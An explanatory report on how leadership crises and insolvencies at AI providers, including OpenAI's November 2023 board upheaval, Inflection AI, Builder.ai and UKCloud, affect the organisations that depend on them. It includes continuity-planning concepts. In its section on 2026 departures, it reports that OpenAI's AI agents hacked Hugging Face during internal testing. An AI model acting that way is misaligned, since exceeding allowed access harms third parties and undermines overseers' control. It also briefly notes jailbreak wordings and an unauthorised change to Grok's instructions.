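# Leadership upheaval at AI model providers and how the organisations that depend on them can plan for it

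## How organisations depend on frontier models, and who controls the providers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as the most capable the public can get, not as a separate kind of AI, so each model loses that status as better ones arrive. Providers are the few companies that build these models and sell access to them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

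Businesses and public bodies use frontier models to answer customers, write software and read documents, but very few of them hold a copy of the model. Their software sends each request over the internet through an API (application programming interface) to a model that runs on someone else's computers. The request contains text, the name of the model and a key, a long password that identifies the paying account. The answer usually comes back within seconds, and the provider charges by the amount of text. The provider can remotely cancel the key or put a different model behind the same name.

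An organisation that relies on a provider's frontier model depends on the provider's machines, on who runs the provider, and on what the provider is allowed to do. A sudden breakdown or change in either of the last two is a governance failure. The best-known case is OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023, but boards, staff, creditors, rival companies and governments have all caused such failures.

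Estimates of how widely organisations use AI vary with what they count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function around the turn of 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) puts the share of firms at a quarter. A survey of senior managers cited by the Federal Reserve (2026) gives a much higher figure because it counts workers, with about 54% of the labour force working at firms that use language models.

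### Three routes to a model

The simplest way to use a frontier model is to contract directly with its provider. The customer opens an account, gets an API key and sends requests to the provider's own servers.

A customer can also go through a cloud company, which rents out computing power and resells other firms' models. Amazon sells Anthropic's Claude this way, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's GPT models. The customer then deals with the cloud company for the contract, billing and security checks. Smaller resellers offer access to dozens of models with a single key. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) combined several routes, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models directly, Google's newest models through Google's cloud, and older Google models through a reseller called OpenRouter.

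The third route is through software bought from another company, where the buyer may not know which model provider it depends on. According to Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI*, Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which runs largely on OpenAI's models, is approved or in use at 73% of the largest companies, compared with 44% for OpenAI's own business product. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, observes that firms' lists of what their services rely on are often incomplete because of such hidden dependencies. A vendor may add a model to its product, or a project team may build one into a workflow, without anyone recording it.

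### How few providers there are

The firmest figures come from finance, where supervisors ask firms what they run. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in finance, surveyed 196 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Systems from outside suppliers made up 39% of the AI in use, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35%. Three companies held 79% of the cloud and computing relationships. In the Bank's 2024 report of the same name, the top three accounted for 73% of the cloud suppliers that firms named and 44% of the model suppliers. Different firms answered in the two years, so the rise from 73% to 79% may mean little, but that difference is less likely to explain the rise from 35% to 53%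 in outside suppliers' share of highly material systems.

The picture is similar worldwide. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), economists from the Bank for International Settlements write that five providers account for over 80% of the foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) in use among respondents. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who ran the survey, found that 76% of financial firms use OpenAI's models, 57% use Google's and 35% use Anthropic's. They also found that 43% of regulators worry about concentration, compared with 28% of firms.

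Use in research is even more concentrated on one provider. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) counted 20,575 scientific papers that used a closed model (one that only its maker can run or license) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 95% of them used an OpenAI model. The count includes years when OpenAI had few rivals, so it overstates the company's current lead.

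Most figures on providers' shares of the wider business market come from investors and need careful reading. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) gives 2025 spending shares of 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google, using figures from Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives of very large companies and put OpenAI's share at about 56%. Those executives expected 2026 shares of 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Each investor found its own company in the lead, but the three providers' combined share is 88% in Menlo's figures and 89% in the executives' forecast, and that total matters more than the order to a customer worried about dependence.

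Most large firms use several providers. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% had three or more model families in testing or production, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI models are the favorites for enterprise users right now*. This may give them some protection, but only 11% of teams changed provider over a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from the same vendor, and *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* concludes that companies add providers and seldom swap them. A firm that runs its customer chat on GPT and its programming on Claude depends on both providers unless it has checked that either model can do the other's work.

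### Who can change a provider's course

OpenAI became a for-profit public benefit corporation in late 2025, and its non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept a 26% stake, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The Foundation also appoints and can remove the company's directors, which gives it more power than its stake suggests. Under terms agreed with the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, a Foundation safety committee can halt a model's release. So a small group can still change the company's direction quickly. At the time of the conversion, nearly the same people sat on both boards.

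Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Outsiders can't easily judge how the trustees and the big shareholders would fare in an open conflict, since none has happened in public.

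Google belongs to Alphabet, a listed company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. A boardroom coup is therefore unlikely, and Alphabet's advertising income makes insolvency a remote prospect. The main risk for Google's customers is an ordinary business decision to end or reprice a product. Control is more concentrated at xAI, the maker of Grok. SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, bought xAI in February 2026.

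Investors have influence beyond their votes. OpenAI has lost billions of dollars a year and needs its backers to keep funding it. Some backers also resell the models. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic and sell its models through their clouds. Neely (2026) notes in *Your AI supplier's concentration risk is your risk* that a vendor may depend on a few big customers and a steady supply of capital.

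Governments can put pressure on a provider without owning shares in it. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over the terms on which the military could use Claude.

### How an upheaval reaches the customer

A provider can stop serving some of its customers. In June 2024 OpenAI told users in China that it would block their API traffic from 9 July, about two weeks later. Microsoft said that its own offer of OpenAI's models to customers in China had not changed. Access to the same models depended on who supplied them, so organisations have good reason to know whether theirs come directly from the developer or through another company.

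A provider can change its terms of use while its service keeps running. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by groups from China or other countries where it does not sell, wherever those companies operate. A Singapore subsidiary of such a group that had been a legitimate customer fell outside the terms without changing what it did.

The model can start to behave differently while the service stays up. In May 2025 Grok's public bot on the social network X began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI said that someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation. The bot stayed online throughout. Shelby uses the term "silent degradation" for cases like this, in which answers arrive on time and in the right format but are wrong more often, and monitors that check only for outages detect no problem. Customers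 face an extra difficulty when a product routes requests between models. As Afridi and colleagues explain, GPT-5 uses a router to send each request to a faster or a more thorough model, so a change in the routing can alter the answers while the product's name stays the same.

Finally, a provider can lose the staff who develop and support its product. In June 2024 Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team of Adept, a start-up that was building AI agents for businesses. Adept stayed in business but gave up its plan to build its own general-purpose models. After such a deal, the product keeps working at first, but bug reports take longer to resolve, the promised next version doesn't come, and after some months the product is behind its rivals.

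### Why this differs from an outage

In the first minutes, a customer may be unable to tell a governance failure from a technical fault because both can appear as error messages, though what follows differs in most important ways.

| | Technical fault | Governance failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Software error, broken hardware, overload | A decision or dispute among directors, owners, staff, creditors or officials |
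| Warning | Usually none | Anything from none to weeks; sometimes a public quarrel comes first |
| Length | Mostly minutes or hours | Days, months or for good, and often nobody can name an end date |
| Remedy | The provider's engineers repair it and the same service returns | The customer moves, renegotiates or goes without; the provider may be unable or unwilling to help |

Most software that calls a model can handle only technical failures. The research team that used OpenRouter programmed its software to retry up to five times, waiting one second before the first retry and doubling the wait each time. The waits add up to 31 seconds, which is sensible when a server is busy but doesn't help when a contract has been cancelled.

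### The planning terms, on a small example

A hypothetical home insurer receives 600 claim letters a day. A frontier model reads each letter, extracts the policy number, the date and the damage, and registers the claim. The insurer has also bought a website chat assistant from a vendor that uses the same model provider.

The insurer has a concentration risk, the danger of relying on one supplier, or on several that share a weak point. Neither use may look alarming on its own. Shelby gives a similar case, in which one provider supports a customer assistant, some office tools and a document reader, and the exposure becomes clear only when someone considers these uses together. If the insurer bought a second model through the same cloud company, a single event there could disable both models, which is called a common-cause failure.

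The impact tolerance is the longest interruption to a service that an organisation has decided to accept. British financial regulators require firms to set one for each important service. Say the insurer decides that no letter may wait more than two working days. Shelby argues that for AI the tolerance must cover correctness as well as time, so the insurer also counts the service as failed if more than 3% of policy numbers are wrong. To measure that, it runs 300 old letters with known correct answers through the model every morning. These letters are its acceptance tests, and it would also use them to decide whether a replacement is fit for the work.

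A fallback is a second model, or a manual procedure, ready to take over, and failover is moving the work to it. The insurer has kept ten clerks who can each register 40 letters a day. They clear 400 of the 600 letters that arrive daily, so the backlog grows by 200 a day. At the end of the fourth day it reaches 800 letters, which is two days' work for the clerks and the most the insurer can tolerate, so a second model has to be running by then. If the insurer had let the clerks go, or if they had not registered a letter by hand for two years, the fallback would exist only in the plan, and Shelby does not count such a fallback as a control.

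The second model could come from another provider, or it could be an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for others to download. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking anyone. The insurer might also try to negotiate escrow, in which a third party holds the software or the weights and releases them if agreed conditions are met, such as the supplier's insolvency.

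The exit plan is a written, tested plan for leaving the supplier without interrupting the service. For the insurer, it lists who may order the switch, where the instructions and test letters are kept, which contract covers the replacement, and how many days the move took at the last rehearsal. Neely would not require this for every use, because making work portable costs money and slows teams down, and one supplier is the right choice for a low-stakes task. The insurer can probably manage without the website assistant for a week, but it cannot go that long without the claims letters.

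## OpenAI, November 2023: the board removes the chief executive

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night, almost the whole staff had threatened to leave and Altman had the job back. The models kept answering requests, apart from problems on one afternoon, but many customers spent those days asking rival providers for help because nobody could tell them who would be running OpenAI's systems a week later.

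### The five days

The directors told Altman of his removal on a video call around noon, California time, and announced it about half an hour later. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. O'Brien (2023) reported that Microsoft, the largest investor, had little notice but said the same day that it remained committed to Murati's team.

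Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign but then let the deadline pass. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as go-between. The talks failed, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

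On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. In a letter to the directors, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign and join Microsoft unless the board stepped down. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had helped to dismiss Altman and now apologised for it.

The two sides settled late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal (Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) gave up their seats. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In March 2024 the investigators, from the law firm WilmerHale,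 concluded that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal, and Altman rejoined the board.

### Why four directors could act but could not prevail

OpenAI, Inc., a charity, controlled the company that sold the models. Its bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Three resignations had cut the board to six members, so Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo formed a majority.

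Investors had no lawful way to overrule the board. Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit arm (Crouse, 2023, *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board*) but had no board seat. According to Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, OpenAI had asked investors in that arm to accept that its charter came first, even at the expense of their stake. The independent directors owned no shares, so they would not lose money if the company's valuation fell.

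The directors were in a weak position because OpenAI's staff could leave. Nadella offered a job at Microsoft to any OpenAI employee who wanted one, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, offered to match their pay. Hetzner argues that the threat of losing so many employees ended the affair. Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Microsoft also supplied much of the computing power that OpenAI's models ran on.

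The directors also lost the support of the people they had put in charge. Murati spent two days as interim chief trying to bring Altman and Brockman back, and Shear threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter account of the week. Some of the case against Altman came out only in May 2024, when Toner said that he had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT, and had described the company's safety processes inaccurately. A fuller explanation on the first day might have kept more of the staff on the directors' side, though the share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have given them reasons to back Altman.

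A customer who read OpenAI's legal documents in October 2023 would have learned that a few directors could remove the chief executive overnight, but not that the staff and one investor could reverse the decision within a week.

### What customers did

On the Monday, The Information reported that more than 100 OpenAI customers had contacted Anthropic over the weekend. Others had approached Google Cloud and Cohere, a smaller developer of models for businesses. The Anthropic figure came from one unnamed person. It counts enquiries, so it could include companies that only asked for a price list, and it does not show whether any customer moved work.

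Many customers were looking instead at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which offered its own copies of OpenAI's models. This was probably the easiest move, since customers could keep the same model and most of their instructions and tests. Switching would have protected them if OpenAI's operations had collapsed, but they would still have depended on OpenAI for the next model.

Amazon's cloud business set up a team to answer questions from OpenAI's customers, according to *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny* (Wahba, 2023). A week after Altman's return, the cloud business's chief executive, Adam Selipsky, cited the crisis as proof that there would "not be one model to rule them all" (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*). That week Amazon launched a business chatbot that used several developers' models.

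Morgan Stanley, which used OpenAI's technology in a chatbot that helps its wealth managers with research, was planning to shift to Microsoft's services. Wahba, citing The Information, notes that the bank had made this plan well before the dismissal, so the crisis could at most have affected its timing.

Some customers were content. Analytics India Magazine quoted Mike Buckley, the head of Be My Eyes, an app that helps blind people, as being "100% behind OpenAI" and praising its support during the crisis. Be My Eyes had been a showcase partner for OpenAI, so other customers may have received less attention.

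Alexander Kirss of the research firm Gartner told Wahba that organisations rarely write the risk of a chief executive's departure into a contract, though they should plan for it. So a customer who wanted to leave on 20 November would generally have had to use the contract's ordinary terms, which OpenAI had not broken by changing its chief executive.

On 29 November OpenAI published a message in which Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single customer or employee. Altman had the most to gain from the claim about customers. He made it only a week after his return, and large companies rarely change supplier that fast. A customer could also have kept its OpenAI account and sent new work elsewhere. Still, no large customer had publicly announced that it was leaving, so the claim is probably true in the narrow sense that no major customer closed its account that week.

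### The service during the crisis

The most serious technical failure of those days came on the afternoon of Tuesday 21 November, while the two sides were still negotiating. From 1:48 to 5:21 Pacific time, a large share of requests to OpenAI failed, including three in four requests to ChatGPT at the worst point. In its account of the incident, OpenAI traced the fault to database maintenance. Two copies of the database that other systems read from stopped at the same moment, and the service that checks users' identity across all its products depended on them.

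Business customers fared better than people using ChatGPT. During the incident, OpenAI said the effect on chat completions, the standard API request for an answer from a model, was minimal, while other API functions partly failed. *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* (2023), a log kept by the outage tracker IsDown, puts the first public notice about twenty minutes after the failures began. So OpenAI's engineers, nearly all of whom had threatened to quit, were still watching the systems and telling customers what they knew.

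OpenAI's services were having trouble before the crisis began, though the crisis may have distracted staff. Outages on 8 and 9 November followed a flood of hostile traffic, according to Search Engine Journal. On 12 November the API and ChatGPT went down, and OpenAI's status page shows that they recovered 47 minutes after the first notice. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board Replaces Sam Altman as CEO, Saying New Leadership Needed* reported that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for the paid version of ChatGPT three days before the dismissal because demand was straining its systems. Judged by error rates alone, the days before the dismissal were about as bad for customers as the days after it.

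OpenAI kept its staff, kept its service running, and did not change its terms or prices because of the dispute. But for five days, customers had to decide whether to start moving to another provider without knowing how the dispute would end.

### If the staff had left

Fewer people would have left than the 745 who signed the letter. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, and signing a letter is easier than changing jobs. But even if only half of the signatories had left, OpenAI would have lost much of its knowledge of how its own systems worked. The departures never happened, so the order of failures below is inferred from what OpenAI's staff were doing that month.

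Customers would have noticed nothing at first, because a trained model answers requests automatically. Incident response, the work of finding and repairing faults, would probably have failed first. OpenAI had three serious incidents in the two weeks from 8 to 21 November, so at that rate a depleted company would have faced another within about a week. The repair on 21 November took three and a half hours with a full staff. Engineers failed to revive the broken database copies, then failed to start replacements in other regions, and finally got two new copies running with their service provider's help. A few remaining engineers who had never worked on that database might have needed days.

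Capacity would have been the next problem, though this is less certain. Demand already exceeded what OpenAI's machines could handle, and staff had to decide which products got them and when to stop taking subscribers. Without those staff, the service would have slowed at busy hours within weeks. But departing customers would have reduced demand, which might have ended the shortage.

Safety updates would have stopped without any error message. Users constantly find new wordings that get a model to break its rules, and the provider has to adjust its filters and the model in response. If OpenAI had stopped doing so, a bank's customer assistant would have stayed online while becoming easier to abuse. The bank would have noticed only if its acceptance tests included attempts at misuse. Some regulated customers might have stopped using the service before it became easier to abuse, because they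 could no longer show that anyone was supervising it.

Customers would have felt the loss of new models last. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, was still ahead of its rivals in November 2023 and would have remained useful for months without changes. The departures would have hurt customers once competitors caught up and OpenAI had no successor to offer.

Microsoft could have kept a good part of OpenAI's service running. It licensed OpenAI's technology and ran its copies of the models in its own cloud with its own support staff, so Azure customers could have carried on with the existing models even if OpenAI's operations had stopped. OpenAI's direct customers could have moved to Azure too, but they would have needed new contracts and had to compete for Azure's limited supply of chips. Microsoft could not simply have taken over ChatGPT, which belonged to OpenAI. The researchers who built the models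 would have been Microsoft employees by then, but they would have needed time to set up, and a legal dispute over what they could bring with them might have slowed them further. A smaller provider, Inflection AI, did lose its leaders and most of its staff to Microsoft four months later.

The sensible response on 20 November therefore depended on how a customer accessed the model. An Azure customer could reasonably wait. A direct customer with important work on the API had good reason to open an Azure account that day and run its tests there, and would have lost little by doing so if Altman returned. A customer who needed new models more than a steady service had to look at Anthropic or Google, which would take longer.

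### Who has controlled OpenAI since

Since OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit board no longer has sole control of the for-profit arm (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The company now has its own board, whose directors must by law weigh shareholders' interests alongside its public purpose. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, has kept its power over who sits on that board, and a majority of the directors can still dismiss a chief executive, as at most companies. A repeat of November 2023 is less likely because investors have a recognised place in the structure, but it is still possible. The API continued as before through the restructuring.

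Elon Musk's lawsuit threatened a larger upheaval than the one in 2023. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking a promise to keep it a charity. He asked the court to unwind the for-profit company, remove both men and award damages. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) puts the damages sought at up to $134 billion, and Goldman puts them at $150 billion. If the court had granted all of this, OpenAI would have lost its two most senior people at once. Customers would have had to work out who owed them service under their contracts, and investors might have stopped paying for its computing.

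The case ended on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its finding. The jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and they did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk therefore called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

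An appeal looks unlikely to succeed. Gonzalez Rogers said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, and Shubha Ghosh, a law professor whose comments Syracuse University College of Law published, thinks appeals on such time limits very rarely succeed. Even if Musk won, there would probably be further proceedings before any judge ordered a change at OpenAI. Customers would get months or years of notice, whereas Altman's colleagues had half an hour in 2023. The suit is worth watching, but it had no visible effect on the service while it ran.

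### The departures of 2026

The brain drain that commentators predicted in November 2023 did arrive, but slowly. By April 2026 only Altman and Brockman remained of OpenAI's eleven founders, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*. Sutskever was one of the founders who had left, and Murati, who joined the company in 2018, had gone too. The company kept releasing models in the meantime, so customers never had a weekend on which they needed to act. The pace picked up in 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), Fortune (2026) and Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, among others, reported:

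| 2026 | Who left or stepped back | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| April | Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy for products, on medical leave; the heads of the Sora video project and of science; the technology chief for business applications | Brockman took over products, at first temporarily |
| June | Barret Zoph, head of enterprise sales, five months after rejoining | |
| July | Simo, for good, though still an adviser; Johannes Heidecke, head of safety | One executive now oversees both research and safety |
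| August | Brad Lightcap, the former operations chief; Denise Dresser, the revenue chief; Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics; the chief futurist; Chris Malone, head of data centres | Dali Rajic, from the security company Wiz, replaced Dresser; three managers share Malone's job |

Malone was the fourteenth senior person to leave during the year, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. The total depends on who qualifies as senior, and some reporters count seven since April.

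Brockman took on more responsibility with each round of departures. He officially took control of products in May, according to Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026), which cites Wired. By late August Altman was still chief executive but Brockman ran the company from day to day, according to Parekh's *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (2026), which summarises The Verge. Parekh reads this as a deliberate reorganisation ahead of a stock-market listing. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also describes the exits as a clearing-out of weak leaders, and Brockman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's fame means "every departure gets scrutinized". Some of those who think the exits were healthy have an interest in the listing, but the sales figures so far support their view. Parekh, citing the Financial Times,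 reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in the quarter to late August, to more than $40 billion, thanks to a cheaper new model.

Some of the changes affected customers. In the spring, according to The Next Web, OpenAI was closing exploratory products to concentrate on ChatGPT and the API, so anyone who had built on a closed product had to find a replacement. API customers benefited, since the company was putting more effort into what they buy. Large customers also saw the heads of enterprise sales and of revenue leave within about two months. Their successors can revise discounts or forget unwritten promises, which is a good reason to put such promises in the contract.

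The safety changes are harder for customers to assess. Fortune notes that Heidecke left a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during internal testing. The timing alone doesn't show that the departure and the breach were related. Customers can still ask OpenAI who now has the authority to stop an unsafe test or release, and whether that person is also responsible for releasing new models.

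In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

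Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing the messages. The API worked as usual and customers had no measurable losses, but they may lose information. Few customers can test a frontier model for dangerous behaviour themselves, so they rely on the provider's staff to raise problems and on outside evaluators to publish them. If OpenAI's researchers now hesitate to talk to METR, customers will learn of faults later, and their own monitoring will not reveal the delay.

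## Inflection AI, Builder.ai and UKCloud: providers that lost their leaders or their money

In March 2024 most of Inflection AI's staff left for Microsoft, as OpenAI's staff had only threatened to do. Builder.ai, which sold AI-assisted software building, and UKCloud, which rented computing power and storage to British public bodies, ran out of money. Of the three, only Inflection built its own AI models. No maker of frontier models has yet become insolvent, so the best evidence of how insolvency affects customers comes from companies that supplied other online services.

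### Inflection AI: the staff leave and the chatbot stays

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Its main product was Pi, a free chatbot built for friendly conversation. The company raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from backers that included Microsoft, and on 7 March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, a model it described as close to GPT-4. Twelve days later Microsoft announced that Suleyman and Simonyan would run its new consumer AI division. Most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees followed them.

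Customers had no warning, and the outward signs pointed the other way, since Inflection was well funded and had just released its best model.

Microsoft licensed Inflection's models instead of buying the company. The Information reported that it paid about $650 million, mostly for the licence, and Inflection used much of the money to repay its investors. Inflection kept its name, its models and its users. A contract clause that lets a customer leave when a supplier changes owner would probably not have helped, because the owners were the same as before. Britain's competition authority still treated the deal as a merger, and cleared it in September 2024.

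Pi stayed online under a new chief executive, Sean White. In August 2024 Inflection announced limits on free use and gave users a way to export their conversations. The export worked well for anyone who wanted a record of past chats, but users who moved to another company's chatbot would lose Pi's manner of answering, which came from the model. Pi was still running in 2025, more than a year after the people who made it had left.

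Inflection had only just begun to sell to businesses when its founders left, so few companies had important work on its API. White made businesses the main market. In October 2024 Inflection launched a business version that ran on Intel's chips, and it offered to let customers own the model tuned on their data and run it on their own machines. A month later White said Inflection would no longer compete to build the next generation of models.

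A business that chose Inflection in early March 2024 because it expected the models to keep pace with OpenAI's had therefore lost that reason for using them within eight months, even if none of its requests had ever failed. The case is less informative about repairs and capacity, because a chatbot with a modest audience is much easier for a skeleton staff to run than ChatGPT was in November 2023.

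### Builder.ai: the lenders take the cash

Builder.ai, a London company, helped clients without their own programmers get custom apps. It had raised $445 million since 2012, according to Sifted's *Microsoft-backed AI startup Builder.ai enters insolvency proceedings* (2025). It was a customer of the frontier model providers, not one of them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* describes how its code-generation tool used GPT and Claude, and how its engineers ran their own coding tests on each new model and picked the one that did best. If OpenAI had failed, Builder.ai's engineers would already have had the tests they needed to choose a replacement.

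Builder.ai's own customers were in a weaker position, although they had more warning than Inflection's. In October 2024 the company borrowed $50 million from a group of lenders led by the Israeli firm Viola Credit. It had told them to expect sales of $220 million for 2024, but the real figure was about $50 million, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025). The founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, stepped down as chief executive early in 2025 and Manpreet Ratia replaced him. Existing investors put in $75 million in March. The company also restated its accounts, and in April it cut 220 of its 770 staff, as The Stack (2025) reported. A customer who followed the news had about two months to ask for a copy of its code.

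Builder.ai collapsed within days. In a leaked memo, which Silicon Canals (2025) reproduced, Ratia wrote that the lenders had cited technical breaches of the loan's conditions, taken more than $40 million from the company's accounts and blocked the rest. He told Bloomberg that they had taken $37 million and left $5 million (*Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized*, 2025). Currency controls in India tied up the remainder. The company could not pay wages that week. It also defaulted on a deal with Amazon's cloud business, which had agreed to halve an overdue bill of $88 million if Builder.ai paid in instalments.

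Ratia blamed the lenders, who he said had given "repeated verbal assurances" of support, though the memo is only one side's account. According to the memo, Ratia had cut cash losses from $32 million to $16 million, and the company had reached 74% of its sales target for the quarter with half the quarter left. If the loss figure covers a quarter, as the memo's figure for expenses does, the money the lenders took would have lasted roughly seven months. A customer who asked in early May whether the company was safe could have received an honest and fairly reassuring answer. The loan terms, which customers almost never see, mattered more than the rate of spending.

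After the announcement on 20 May, Builder.ai promised to work with administrators, who run an insolvent British company and can keep it trading while they look for a buyer. In June its parent company, Engineer.ai, filed for Chapter 7 liquidation in Delaware with more than $50 million in liabilities, according to *AI Coding App Co. Hits Ch. 7 After Legal Challenges* (Zigterman, 2025). In Chapter 7, a court-appointed trustee sells what is left, and the business normally stops. Two months after the US filing, Builder.ai had still not appointed administrators in Britain, according to BusinessCloud (2025). About 200 former British employees could not claim redundancy money from the state, because a claim needs the case number that comes with a formal appointment.

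There is little evidence of what customers recovered. The National (2025) found that Builder.ai had closed comments on its LinkedIn post about the insolvency, so a reader asked under another post what the company was doing to get customers the code for finished apps they had paid for. StartupTalky's *Builder.ai Bankruptcy* repeats an adviser's account of a client who had paid for a $65,000 education app and could not get the code. "There's nobody left to give it to me," the client reportedly said. The article's details should be treated with caution because it puts the staff at 1,500, about twice The Stack's figure, but the complaint fits what is known about the insolvency. Ratia had promised to handle customers' data and intellectual property properly, but by then the company had no money to pay the people who would have done it.

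What a customer could save therefore depended mostly on what it had copied beforehand. A customer with the source code in its own storage could hire another developer and move the app to another host. If it also had a recent copy of its database, it could reopen with its users' accounts intact. A customer with only a login had to ask the trustee for a copy of the code, even if the contract said the customer owned it. Anyone seeking a refund would have ranked behind the lenders, who had already taken the cash.

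Rocket.new, an Indian company that lets people build apps by describing them, is closing in a more orderly way. Its attempt to raise $40–50 million collapsed after accountants reportedly found that its revenue was far below what it had claimed (Faisal, 2026, *Rocket.new to Shut Down on December 31 After $40-50 Million Fundraise Collapses*). On 28 November 2026 it told users that building would stop on 5 December and the platform would close on 31 December. Until then, they can download their projects or copy them to GitHub, a site where developers store code. The company has promised to refund unused subscriptions by the end of the year. Both companies had overstated their sales, but Rocket.new apparently decided to stop while it could still pay for a month of servers.

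### UKCloud: a liquidator runs a cloud company

UKCloud sold hosting only to the public sector, including the Ministry of Defence, the Met Office (the national weather service), police forces and the health service. Some customers bought from it directly, and others used software that suppliers ran on its machines. Trendall (2022), in *Cabinet Office warned of ‘serious risk’ to services*, notes that its last published accounts covered the year to March 2020. They showed a loss of £16.5 million on revenue of £38.2 million, compared with a loss of £2.5 million the year before. When the company failed in October 2022, those figures were two and a half years old.

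A more direct warning came in late 2021, when Computer Weekly reported that the Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates government purchasing, was steering departments away from UKCloud because of worries about its finances. Officials disputed the report at the time, according to The Stack's coverage of the company's failure. Whatever officials had told them, most departments that used UKCloud had moved by the time it failed. An executive at a small supplier to the health service had heard nothing through official channels, according to Computing's *NHS supplier on UKCloud complains of 700% price increase*.

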